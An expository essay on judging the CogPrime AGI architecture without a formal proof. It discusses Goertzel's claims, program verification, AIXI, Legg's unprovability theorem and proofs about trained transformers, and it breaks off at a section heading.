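# Judging whether a large cognitive architecture will work without a formal proof

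## What is being claimed, and the project that raised the question

A cognitive architecture is a design that specifies the components of a mind-like system and how they interact. Typical components are a memory store, a reasoning procedure, a way of learning new skills and a rule for deciding what to attend to. These components and their connections stay the same while the system's knowledge keeps changing. Soar and ACT-R, both decades old, are the classic examples.

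Some of these designs aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle a wide range of tasks and environments, here usually at about human level. Nobody can prove in advance that such a design will produce general intelligence, or test the finished system before it exists. Funders, researchers and critics still have to judge the design, and it is not obvious what evidence they should use.

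The difficulty is greatest for an integrated architecture, whose designers expect general intelligence to come from several different components working together. A researcher who trains one kind of network by one procedure can enlarge the network, give it more data and measure the result at each size. The small version is at least arguably representative of the large one. An integrated architecture with only half its components is a different system from the finished one, so measurements on it are harder to interpret.

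### CogPrime in outline

The question came up in an unusually open way with CogPrime, an AGI design by Ben Goertzel and his colleagues. Goertzel trained as a mathematician before turning to AI. CogPrime grew out of two earlier systems, Webmind in the late 1990s and then the Novamente Cognition Engine. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) gives an overview of the design. The full description, by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, takes more than a thousand pages. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* covers the general theory and the system's cognitive and ethical development, and *Part 2* covers the detailed mechanisms.

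CogPrime is an AGI design, and OpenCog is the open-source software framework in which the team built part of it. OpenCog could host other AGI designs, and a different team could build CogPrime on other software. A bug in OpenCog is therefore weak evidence against CogPrime, and the commercial success of one OpenCog module is weak evidence for it. Goertzel later called the design PrimeAGI, and *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete rewrite of the framework that keeps the same core cognitive theories.

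Goertzel's case for integration rests on a hypothesis about why AI had not yet produced human-like general intelligence. He thinks intelligence depends on certain high-level structures emerging across a system's whole body of knowledge. In his view, no single known algorithm produces those structures, and nobody had yet correctly combined several to produce them, which is tricky. He was describing the state of knowledge in 2012, not claiming that a single algorithm could never work. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues went further and predicted that human-level AGI would not come from "simplistic cognitive architectures", a phrase they applied to the large language models of the day and to anything centred on them. Even if that prediction is right, it is only a reason to integrate something and does not show whether this particular integration would work.

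The design starts by dividing memory into kinds, each with its own method of learning or reasoning. The pairings in the table come from Goertzel's overview.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Process attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a logic for uncertain statements |
| Procedural | Ways of doing things, stored as programs | MOSES, which evolves programs; simple hill-climbing search for easier cases |
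| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | An internal simulation of the world |
| Sensory | Low-level perception and movement | DeSTIN, a layered deep-learning system |
| Attentional | What deserves processing time or storage | ECAN, which spreads "importance" through the network by economic rules |
| Intentional | Goals | PLN and ECAN together, with goals written as statements that receive shares of attention |

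The processes share a store called the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. Unusually, one link can join more than two nodes, and a link can point to another link. Nodes and links carry labels and numbers, such as a probability or a degree of importance. The sentence "cats eat mice" becomes a link between the predicate "eat" and the ordered pair of cat and mouse. PLN can then use that link as a premise while ECAN raises or lowers its importance. Some knowledge, such as the contents of the simulated world, is stored elsewhere and accessed through the network.

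Goertzel illustrates how this should work with an agent that must build a surprising structure out of blocks for someone called Bob. An evolutionary search such as MOSES generates candidate building procedures. The agent runs each one in its internal simulation and estimates how much the result would surprise Bob. When the agent thinks about a tower, its attention spreads to other towers it has seen and to things that only resemble towers, such as a snake. This might give it the idea of a tower with a snake's head. If searching its memory for non-block structures worked last time, the agent gives that strategy more resources this time.

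The unifying hypothesis, called cognitive synergy, is that components help one another past obstacles, so that together they do what none can do alone. The obstacle Goertzel has in mind is combinatorial explosion. A reasoning engine has so many possible next inferences, and a program learner so many possible programs, that a search using only one method soon stalls.

Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, gives the idea a sharper form by defining what it is for a process to be stuck and what it would take for another to get it moving. Suppose the system is trying to extend a pattern it has found. PLN does this by chaining inferences forward or backward and estimating their probabilities, MOSES by growing a program step by step, and a pattern miner by something closer to brute force. If PLN stalls, the system can translate the problem into a form that MOSES can work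 on, let MOSES take the step and translate the result back. The detour is worth making when, for processes A and B,

cost(translate A to B) + cost(step in B) + cost(translate B to A) ≪ cost(step in A)

where ≪ means "is much less than". His example is a system that has inferred that Bob is nice and wants to reach the conclusion that Bob is helpful. Getting there by inference alone may cost more than converting "Bob is nice" into the terms of evolutionary learning, finding the answer there and converting it back. Synergy between A and B means that this inequality often holds.

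This definition is useful partly because it shows what someone would have to measure. The translations have to use few computing resources and preserve the structure of the problem. Otherwise the overhead cancels the gain, or the helper works on a distorted version of the problem. But the inequality is a conjecture about how synergetic systems behave, and it does not establish that CogPrime is one. Five years after the overview, Goertzel called his own application of it to the design "hand-wavy". He said the synergy of two of the processes, clustering and concept blending, seemed clear conceptually, but nobody had yet studied it systematically by experiment.

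### The exchange of 2011

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum focused on rationality and the risks of AI, asked Goertzel which charity he would choose if he had to donate $100,000. Kruel published the answer in *Ben Goertzel on Charity*. Goertzel said he would give the money to OpenCog, which he had co-founded, because he was sure it could put the money to good use. He added that he did not think OpenCog should get everybody's funding, and that with $100 million he would first have to research other charities.

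Kruel concluded that donors had an alternative to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked mainly on the theory of safe AI. Goertzel had once been its research director. Several readers objected that a founder's good opinion of his own project is very weak evidence. That seems right, although Kruel pointed out that the same objection applies to the Singularity Institute's opinion of itself.

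A more substantial objection came from a reader who knew software engineering but, by his own account, not much about AI. He compared building an AGI with the programming tools of the time to building an aeroplane with Neolithic ones. When pressed, he said OpenCog could succeed only if some AGI program was small and tidy enough for existing software methods to handle and the people in charge had the right idea of how to build it. He thought each condition improbable and the combination "vanishingly unlikely". Another participant replied that people understand aeroplanes and Neolithic tools but not AGI design, so nobody could be confident about how hard it would be. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but it applies to confidence on both sides, including that of OpenCog's roadmap, which listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021. The software was still in progress when those dates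 passed.

The sceptic called the ability to develop an AGI within a decade "a very extraordinary claim", which brought up the maxim that extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence. In reply, a member of the project's Hong Kong team separated two questions. The first was whether the OpenCog design, "or something reasonably similar", would be a successful AGI once the team had fully implemented and tested it. The second was whether anyone could implement and test it within a decade. For the design, he cited publications and talks that combined intuitive arguments, mathematics and empirical results. He said that together these did not constitute "a formal proof that it will work", but he considered them good evidence. On timing, he argued that the design suited existing hardware and software and required no major new conceptual breakthroughs. He allowed that the work might take years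 more or less than planned, depending on funding and on how well other people solved parts of the problem, but with adequate funding it seemed unlikely to need more than about 20 years.

His division between the design and the schedule is worth keeping because the two claims call for different evidence and can fail separately. A project with a sound design may run out of money, or a well-run team may finish every component on schedule and find that the assembled system is not very intelligent. Knowledge about software projects, budgets and staffing helps in judging the schedule but hardly helps in judging the design, while an argument about combinatorial explosion is relevant mainly to the design. A donor who hopes to see the result by a given year needs both claims to be true, which is less likely than either alone. A researcher who only wants to know whether the idea is right can ignore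 the schedule.

Another quarrel in the same thread shows how people confuse the project's progress with whether its completed design would think. A programmer complained that OpenCog was missing proprietary components and that he could not compile it. Project members heatedly denied this. It then emerged that he had downloaded the code in November 2009, before later additions, and he conceded that things might have improved. Both sides were arguing about the state of the code at a certain date, which bears on how far the work had got but hardly at all on whether the finished system would think.

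Even the first half of the claim, "the design works", leaves much unspecified, including the range of tasks. By general intelligence Goertzel means that a system with limited resources can achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings, and he accepts that any real system will be better at some goals than others. He also mentions practical tests that a fully realised CogPrime should pass, including holding an everyday conversation as a human would, graduating from an online university and writing original scientific papers. These tests are so different that a system might pass one and fail the rest, and he does not say which result would settle whether the design works.

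The level of intelligence claimed is also loosely defined. It is human-level, but with significant differences from humans and room to go beyond them. The overview mentions feasible computing resources and available hardware without giving a figure. The system has to be taught, and Goertzel expects it to reach human-level intelligence after "a modest amount of experience" in a reasonably rich, human-like world, which could mean months or many years.

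These gaps matter most if the system falls short. Goertzel's expectation applies to a CogPrime that its builders have fully implemented, tuned and tested, and the project member's version extends to designs that are merely similar. A defender could blame almost any failure on poor tuning, an impoverished environment or too little teaching, sometimes correctly. To make the claim testable, someone has to specify before the trial the tasks, the hardware, the amount of teaching, and how far the builders may alter the design and still call it CogPrime.

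### The fourteen key claims

The year after the exchange, Goertzel argued for the design in his overview with a numbered list of fourteen key claims. He writes that readers who accept them "should probably accept that the CogPrime approach to AGI is a viable one", and that those who reject one or more may find some related aspect of the design unacceptable.

"Probably" and "viable" make the claim a modest one. Elsewhere in the same overview, he calls it plausible that the completed system will reach human level, and the abstract announces an argument that it *will* do so. Critics should specify which claim they are addressing, since a viable approach may only be one worth trying. The overview presents its case for each claim as a qualitative argument. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed conference paper by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues,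 also presents its case this way.

Six of the claims concern a mind's internal workings. General intelligence can come from a system that spends much of its resources pursuing goals, using perception and memory to predict which actions will achieve them (claim 1). Such a system needs different kinds of memory, handled in specialised but compatible ways (2), and processes that can help one another past bottlenecks without slowing everything down (3). It needs what Goertzel calls "glocal" memory, in which knowledge is stored both in a few specific nodes and in patterns spread over many (4). It should recognise large-scale patterns in itself and store them as new items of knowledge (11), and each of its algorithms should favour simple solutions (12).

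Claims 5 to 8 are about the system's body and upbringing. It should sense and move roughly as a human does, though Goertzel says he does not know how close the match must be. It can develop like a human child, learning through a mixture of free exploration and instruction. For language, he proposes giving it built-in grammatical and statistical tools, which it then revises through experience. Most of these claims describe only one workable path or one effective approach, so finding a better one would not refute them.

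Claim 10 is by far the longest, with nine parts, and specifies the tools: uncertain logic for declarative knowledge, evolutionary learning for difficult programs, simulation for episodes, and most of the others in the table above. The wording is again mild, describing PLN as "one good realization" of the required kind of logic and MOSES as one of the required kind of program learning. Outsiders can check these claims more easily than the others because many of the tools can run on their own. But confirming them would show the least about the whole system, which could still stall even if every tool did its own job well.

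Claim 9 is the step from good parts to a mind. According to it, a system should develop certain large structures in its knowledge network if it has adequate mechanisms for each kind of knowledge, can spot patterns in itself, and interacts with a suitable environment for long enough. These structures include a hierarchy from general to specific, a web of associations aligned with that hierarchy, a "self" network that is a rough miniature of the whole, and models of the system itself and of others that reflect one another.

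The argument depends mostly on claims 3 and 9. Claim 3 is that mutual help between processes is important, not that PLN, MOSES, ECAN and the rest will help one another enough. Claim 9 is that a system with "adequate" mechanisms will have the right structures, which leaves open whether CogPrime's mechanisms are adequate. Someone could therefore accept all fourteen claims as written and still reasonably doubt that the finished system would reach human level.

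The last two claims concern ethics and self-improvement. Claim 13 is that an AGI with a commonsensically ethical goal system, and rigorous uncertain inference for handling its goals, should behave far more ethically than any human. Claim 14 is that a sufficiently advanced system of this type should be able to improve itself radically, for instance through automated theorem-proving. Both are bold, but doubting them is no reason to doubt that the design could be intelligent, because a CogPrime that behaved no better than its makers and could not rewrite its own code might still learn and reason across many domains. Claim 13 bears instead on whether anyone should want the project to succeed.

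## What a formal proof could guarantee

A member of OpenCog's Hong Kong team defended the design in 2011 but acknowledged that his evidence did not amount to a formal proof. How much this matters depends on what a proof could have guaranteed.

A proof about a working system needs a specification, which states exactly what the system must do, and a mathematical model of what the system does at each step. It also needs a model of the environment, which covers the inputs that may arrive and, if the system acts, how the world responds. The proof then guarantees that the system will meet the specification if the system and its environment match their models.

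For a program that sorts numbers, all three are easy to write down. The output must contain the same numbers as the input in ascending order, the rules of the programming language determine what each line does, and the environment may supply any finite list that fits in memory. If a memory chip is faulty, the program can return a wrong answer even though the theorem is still true, because the machine no longer matches the model.

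A proof that a system is "generally intelligent" would need an exact definition of the term. Goertzel's working definition is a reasonable account of what people mean, but it is too imprecise to check a proof against. An exact version would have to list the "complicated" goals and surroundings, or give a rule for generating them. It would also have to state how much each one counts and how well the system must do. Reasonable people would make these choices differently, and a proof for one version need not hold for another. Goertzel's practical tests are no easier to specify. To prove that a system will graduate from an online university, someone would have to describe mathematically the lecturers, the other students and the questions they might ask.

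Theorists have mostly avoided this problem by replacing the human world with a class of environments so broad that it presumably includes the real one. This lets them prove theorems, but about the class as a whole rather than the human world in particular.

### What it took to verify a small kernel

The best-known large-scale proof about a program concerns seL4, a microkernel (the small privileged core of an operating system). In 2009 its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves as the kernel's abstract specification allows. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code. It took 200,000 handwritten lines in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step, or roughly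 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. Design, documentation, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years, including much new research and tool-building.

The kernel was a favourable case for formal proof because it is small and engineers can state its duties exactly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues also designed it to keep verification tractable, as they explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. One of the later proofs in the paper shows that the kernel enforces access control correctly. Rules about which program may use which resource translate readily into logic, but no comparable rule exists for "understands what Bob would find surprising".

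Even with the proof, the seL4 project keeps one test suite for performance and another for functionality, partly because some kernel code is assumed correct rather than proved. As evidence that proofs help in practice, the project cites tests of CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. Testers spent about six CPU-years trying to break it with a tool called Csmith, and found none of the middle-stage bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested.

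A team with enough money could try to prove, for instance, that CogPrime's reasoning engine applies the rules of its logic correctly. Such a proof would be useful, but it would only show that the code matches the design. Critics doubt that the design would be intelligent even if it were implemented faithfully.

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about what such proofs establish long before seL4. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces program verification to small programs that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved correct, Turing in 1948.

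In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs would never play the role in software that they play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result elsewhere. Nobody would do this for a long and tedious program verification. Real programs also keep changing, and their specifications are often so complex that verification is hard to justify. The three imagined a programmer who repeatedly submits 20,000 lines to an automatic verifier and always gets the verdict "NOT VERIFIED".

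The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a letter to the editor. He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. In his view, it compared a reasonable engineering approach that ignored verification with an unrealistic programme of verification that only the most naive advocates supported.

seL4 suggests that the pessimism about feasibility was overdone, at least for programs of several thousand lines. Few people will ever read its proof with pleasure, but Isabelle has checked it, so trust in the result no longer depends on a community of patient readers. The complaint about specifications has aged better, and it is the more relevant one for AGI, because a machine can check a proof against a specification but cannot check that the specification captures what people wanted.

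In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer raised an objection that better tools could not remove. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. Deduction can verify an algorithm, but it cannot guarantee what a running program will do, because a running program is a physical process. He concluded that completely reliable verification of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

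*Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field, arguing that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer's distinction still seems correct, since the letter in effect denied only that anyone had claimed otherwise. A conditional guarantee can still be very useful, as the CompCert result illustrates, but how useful depends on how closely reality follows the models. Engineers can measure how often a memory chip departs from its description. Nobody could measure this for a mathematical model of human society, so an AGI proof would be much more exposed to Fetzer's objection than a kernel proof is.

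### Theorems about idealised agents

Marcus Hutter avoided having to describe the human world by considering every computable environment at once. His AIXI, which he presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is an idealised agent: a mathematical definition that assumes unlimited computation. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. At step k of a life lasting m steps, AIXI chooses

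aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from W backwards. U is a fixed universal computer, and each program q takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards, so each q is one way the world might be. The sum excludes any program that contradicts what the agent has already seen. Each remaining program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, ℓ(q), so simpler worlds count for more. The rest of the formula describes how the agent plans ahead. The agent considers each action, averages over what might follow, assumes it will choose as well as possible later on, and adds up the rewards.

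AIXI is therefore defined so that no agent has a higher expected reward under these weights. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, his paper on the simpler problem of sequence prediction, gives the intuition for this result. Giving one environment more weight easily improves a predictor's results there, but probably worsens its results in others.

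No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can finish its sum over all programs q. Hutter defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which does at least as well, in a technical sense, as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl needs on the order of t·2^l steps per cycle. For agents of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the factor 2^l is about 10^301.

AIXI might also do badly on Earth. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that other agents certainly do better there than AIXI, because they start with much knowledge about it. He would not want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

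Pareto optimality has a more basic defect. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments for which Hutter had proved it of AIXI. A policy is a rule that picks an action after each possible history. If some policy were not Pareto optimal, a rival policy would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so after some history the two would choose different actions. But the class contains an environment that produces exactly this history and from then on rewards any agent that made the original policy's choice and gives no reward to one that made the rival's. The original policy does better in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that the rival does at least as well in all of them. The environment is simple enough that the argument also works for much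 smaller classes.

An agent that presses the same button forever is therefore Pareto optimal too. The remaining result is that AIXI is optimal under its own weights, which depend on the choice of U. Leike and Hutter give examples of bad choices. AIXI may still be a useful guide to practical design, but none of these theorems applies to a system such as CogPrime, which must work with limited computation in one particular world.

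Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for a proof that some rewrite of its own code would increase its utility, and makes the change only when it finds one. According to *2006* (2007), his survey of the history of AI, the machine's initial software includes axioms describing its hardware and software, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a goal in the form of a utility function. These are the three ingredients of a proof. Schmidhuber shows in *Gödel Machines* that such a rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must also have proved that searching longer for a better one is not worthwhile. This guarantee applies only if the usefulness of a rewrite "is provable at all". A machine with poor initial software and axioms too weak to prove anything useful about a complicated world would keep running the poor software.

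### Legg's limit on what anyone can prove

AIXI takes its weights from Ray Solomonoff's theory of sequence prediction, which is also elegant, general and incomputable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg found that no computable method can be both simple and comparably powerful, and that beyond a certain level of power, nobody can prove that a given method has that power.

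Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. He allows it unlimited time, memory and data. It learns to predict an infinite sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

1. Take any predictor p and write a program that runs p, looks at its guess and outputs the opposite bit, for ever. If p always guesses 0, for example, the program outputs 1111… The program consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so its output is a sequence hardly more complex than p which p gets wrong every time.
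2. Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p cannot be one of them, so its complexity exceeds n. Since p is at least about as complex as that sequence, p must be at least about n bits long. Legg also constructs predictors with this power that are only slightly longer than n bits, so the bound is close to exact.
3. Choose any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in the system until it finds a proof of this claim for some predictor, and then prints the predictor. The search program is short, because it needs only some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits to write down.
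4. If the search ever succeeded, this short program would be a compact description of a predictor that has no description much shorter than n bits. For large n that is a contradiction. So the system contains no such proof, for any predictor, even though predictors with this power exist.

The last two steps resemble Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Legg estimates that the limit sets in at n of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference computer, so it is not absurdly remote. He extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring reward. He concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

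The requirement that powerful predictors be long does not rule out any cognitive architecture on its own, because a thousand bits is only 125 bytes, and any program people would call a cognitive architecture is far longer. It also does not favour designs with many components, because a long program can predict very badly.

The unprovability result is a stronger objection, but only to an extremely strong claim. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a few thousand bits would eventually predict the output of any pseudorandom generator of that size without error. People cannot do that, and a human-level system would not need to. Legg also shows that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit eventually takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute and unlikely to turn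 up in everyday life. His small predictor is impractical, though, because it has to run every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. A realistic theory would limit the resources of both the predictor and the process generating the sequence, and consider how fast the predictor learns. Legg expects such a theory to be much harder to analyse.

The theorem does not rule out a more limited proof about CogPrime, such as a proof that it learns a particular class of tasks within a given time. It also means that the lack of a proof of very general power is weak evidence against a design, because a system with such power would lack the proof too.

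### A claimed proof that it cannot be done

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove formally that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Their main target is machine learning, but they also argue against assembling a mind from separately built parts, and that argument would also apply to an integrated architecture.

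They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples from a distribution D of situations and the ways people behave in them. She may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation of up to n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the behaviours a human might show in s. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A only has to beat that by a margin ε(n) that does not shrink too quickly as situations grow more complex. Dr. Ingenia's method does not have to find such a program every time. These requirements are deliberately weak, so that a proof that meeting them is intractable would apply all the more to real engineers.

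The proof works by reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, you get samples of inputs paired with a single output bit, and a guarantee that either an efficient program of limited size predicts the bit perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. You have to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could run it on the samples and test whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh ones. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so her method cannot exist.

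Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also argue that engineers cannot both tractably build models of separate capacities and tractably combine them, because that would be a tractable way of building the whole, which contradicts the theorem.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the flaw to the distribution D. D describes human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample. A learning method might work on human behaviour but fail on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction would fail. If the method must work for every such distribution, the theorem is sound, but it is about learning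 more or less anything, which computer scientists have long known to be intractable.

He supports this with a *reductio*. The mathematics doesn't depend on the samples being about people, so the same proof would show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do that years ago. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

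Someone might repair the proof by characterising human behaviour mathematically and showing that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that no method could learn, perhaps people carrying out arbitrary algorithms. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to carry out such algorithms, and that learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps. A repaired proof would probably also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, because a method whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search fails. Guerzhoy does not claim that a repair is impossible or that AGI is feasible.

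His objection seems decisive against the published proof, which leaves the argument about parts without support. Van Rooij and colleagues would need an exact description of human-like behaviour, which they don't have. Anyone hoping to prove that CogPrime *will* work lacks that description too.

### Proofs about trained networks

Researchers have made more progress on narrower questions about networks that already exist. A trained network is an exact mathematical object, and the researcher can choose a modest specification, such as a minimum accuracy on a given task. The researcher can always prove how well the network performs on a dataset by running it on every item and recording the results. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains that this method gives the exact performance but requires the most computation. Work on "compact proofs" aims to use an understanding of the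 network's mechanism to get a good bound with less computation.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on the performance of a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It was a toy network trained to pick the largest of K numbers, a specification that fits in one line. They devised 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and checked that the proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors with no exploitable structure compounded.

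Researchers had to design each of those proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a more automatic method that uses a crosscoder, which re-describes a network's activity across many layers as a combination of simpler features. The main experiments used a small language model that writes children's stories. The resulting bounds were somewhat informative for a single layer of a certain type, but they were vacuous for the full model, meaning true but too loose to rule anything out.

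Part of the error comes from interactions between features. The proof approximates each artificial neuron by its dominant feature, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature accounts on average for only 30% of the total feature strength at the neuron. The researchers raised the share to 80% by penalising interactions during training, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about 20%. Integrated architectures are roughly analogous. Features acting together make the bound worse, and CogPrime's designers want its components to act together as much as possible.

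*BlockCert* (2025) shows how errors build up from layer to layer. It replaces the blocks of a transformer F with approximations to form a new model F̂, and bounds the difference between their outputs:

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ Lⱼ

The error in block i is εᵢ, and Lⱼ limits how much block j can magnify a difference that reaches it. If each of 20 blocks could double a difference, an error of 0.001 in the first block would contribute about 524 to the bound. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. Applying it to a real model is less secure, because the limits on magnification are partly assumed and the errors are measured on sample prompts. The paper disclaims any formal guarantee for all possible inputs.

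Other theorists ask how long training inputs must be for a network that is correct on them to stay correct on longer ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there is no computable bound on this length for transformers in general, and that the problem already arises with two layers in the formal language they used to study them. For transformers that calculate with fixed numerical precision, they found a computable exponential bound and proved that it cannot be improved. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that for idealised single-layer transformers, the required training length grows only polynomially with quantities such as vocabulary size and the desired accuracy, provided the inputs are long enough.

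*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) includes a guarantee that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. Checking every string by brute force is feasible only for very short lengths, since there are more than 10^30 binary strings of length 100. The guarantee also assumes that some transformer computes the target function exactly. Researchers can specify that function for a task like picking the largest number, but for general intelligence they would first have to work out how to define it.

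## Theoretical arguments that fall short of proof

Goertzel considers cognitive synergy essential to CogPrime, but by 2012 he and his colleagues had proved no theorems about it and had observed it only in simple cases. The case for the design therefore depends on arguments weaker than proof. Such arguments can still be useful if they rule out particular ways the design could fail.

### Propositions that would make success likely

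According to a footnote in the overview, an appendix to the full description of CogPrime lists formal propositions that, if true, would make the design likely to succeed as an architecture for general intelligence.

An argument of this form can be sound and still leave success improbable, depending on how probable its propositions are. Suppose a reader gives each of ten propositions a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If "likely" means an 80% chance of success when all ten are true, the argument supports at least a 28% chance of success overall. With 95% for each proposition, that minimum rises to about 48%.

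These are lower bounds, since the system might work even if some propositions are false. Goertzel stresses that not all of his ideas have to be completely correct, and that builders might learn how to improve the system from a version with significant shortcomings. Assuming independence is probably also too pessimistic, because propositions from a single theory are more likely to be true together than ten unrelated guesses.

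Under the conditional argument, a critic who expects the design to fail must reject at least one of the propositions. This is helpful only if the propositions are easier to judge than the conclusion. A proposition that the components will help one another enough to keep their searches manageable would be about as hard to judge as the claim that CogPrime will work. Goertzel and colleagues do not seem to have relied heavily on this material, since a 2013 draft of *Part 2* describes the book's online appendices as not critical to its key ideas.

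Goertzel's mind-world correspondence principle, which is part of the theory behind CogPrime, also falls short of predicting success, because it describes organisms that are already fairly intelligent. Roughly, it holds that the way paths through the world join together should match the way the corresponding paths through the mind join, at least where the organism's goals are concerned. If a trip from the kitchen to the garden consists of one leg to the hall and another from the hall, the organism's representation of the trip should consist of representations of the two legs. A car's route planner has this property too, so even if every intelligent organism has it, the principle could count against a design that lacked it but could not show that a design with it would be intelligent.

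### The brain and the list of functions

Goertzel also cites the human brain, which seems to be a sensible arrangement of diverse structures. If it is, then some combination of specialised parts can produce general intelligence, but this gives much less support to any particular combination.

Evolution adapted the parts of the brain to one another, as it did the organs of the body, whereas AI researchers developed their algorithms in separate communities, on divergent principles, and tuned them for different tasks. Goertzel calls making such components cooperate "a tall order". CogPrime's designers have to produce this cooperation themselves, and he considers it the brain's most important feature.

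He says that CogPrime is not a model of the brain, and some of the differences might matter. CogPrime has a dedicated procedure that looks for large-scale patterns in its own memory, whereas he thinks the brain probably does this less directly. He accepts that the explicit method could be less efficient but knows of no evidence that it is. He also accepts that a childlike CogPrime would not mature as automatically as a human child, because it lacks the developmental mechanisms of a young brain. These may all be reasonable engineering choices, but each makes the brain's success weaker evidence that CogPrime will work.

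The coverage argument starts from a list of what a mind needs. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposed that general intelligence requires a mechanism for each sort of memory, and CogPrime has one for each. If the list is complete, the design will not fail for lack of any way to learn skills or recall events. A pure theorem-prover would fail even this test because it lacks some of these mechanisms.

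But the test is only whether a component exists. MOSES and a search through every possible program in order of length are both ways to learn programs, so both would pass. The list may also be incomplete, because it reflects the psychology of the time. Goertzel says he compiled a related list, of the competencies a human-level system should display, "somewhat opportunistically" and does not consider it exhaustive. Someone who thinks one learning procedure could acquire several of these functions will also see the separate components as a design choice, not a requirement.

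### "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before"

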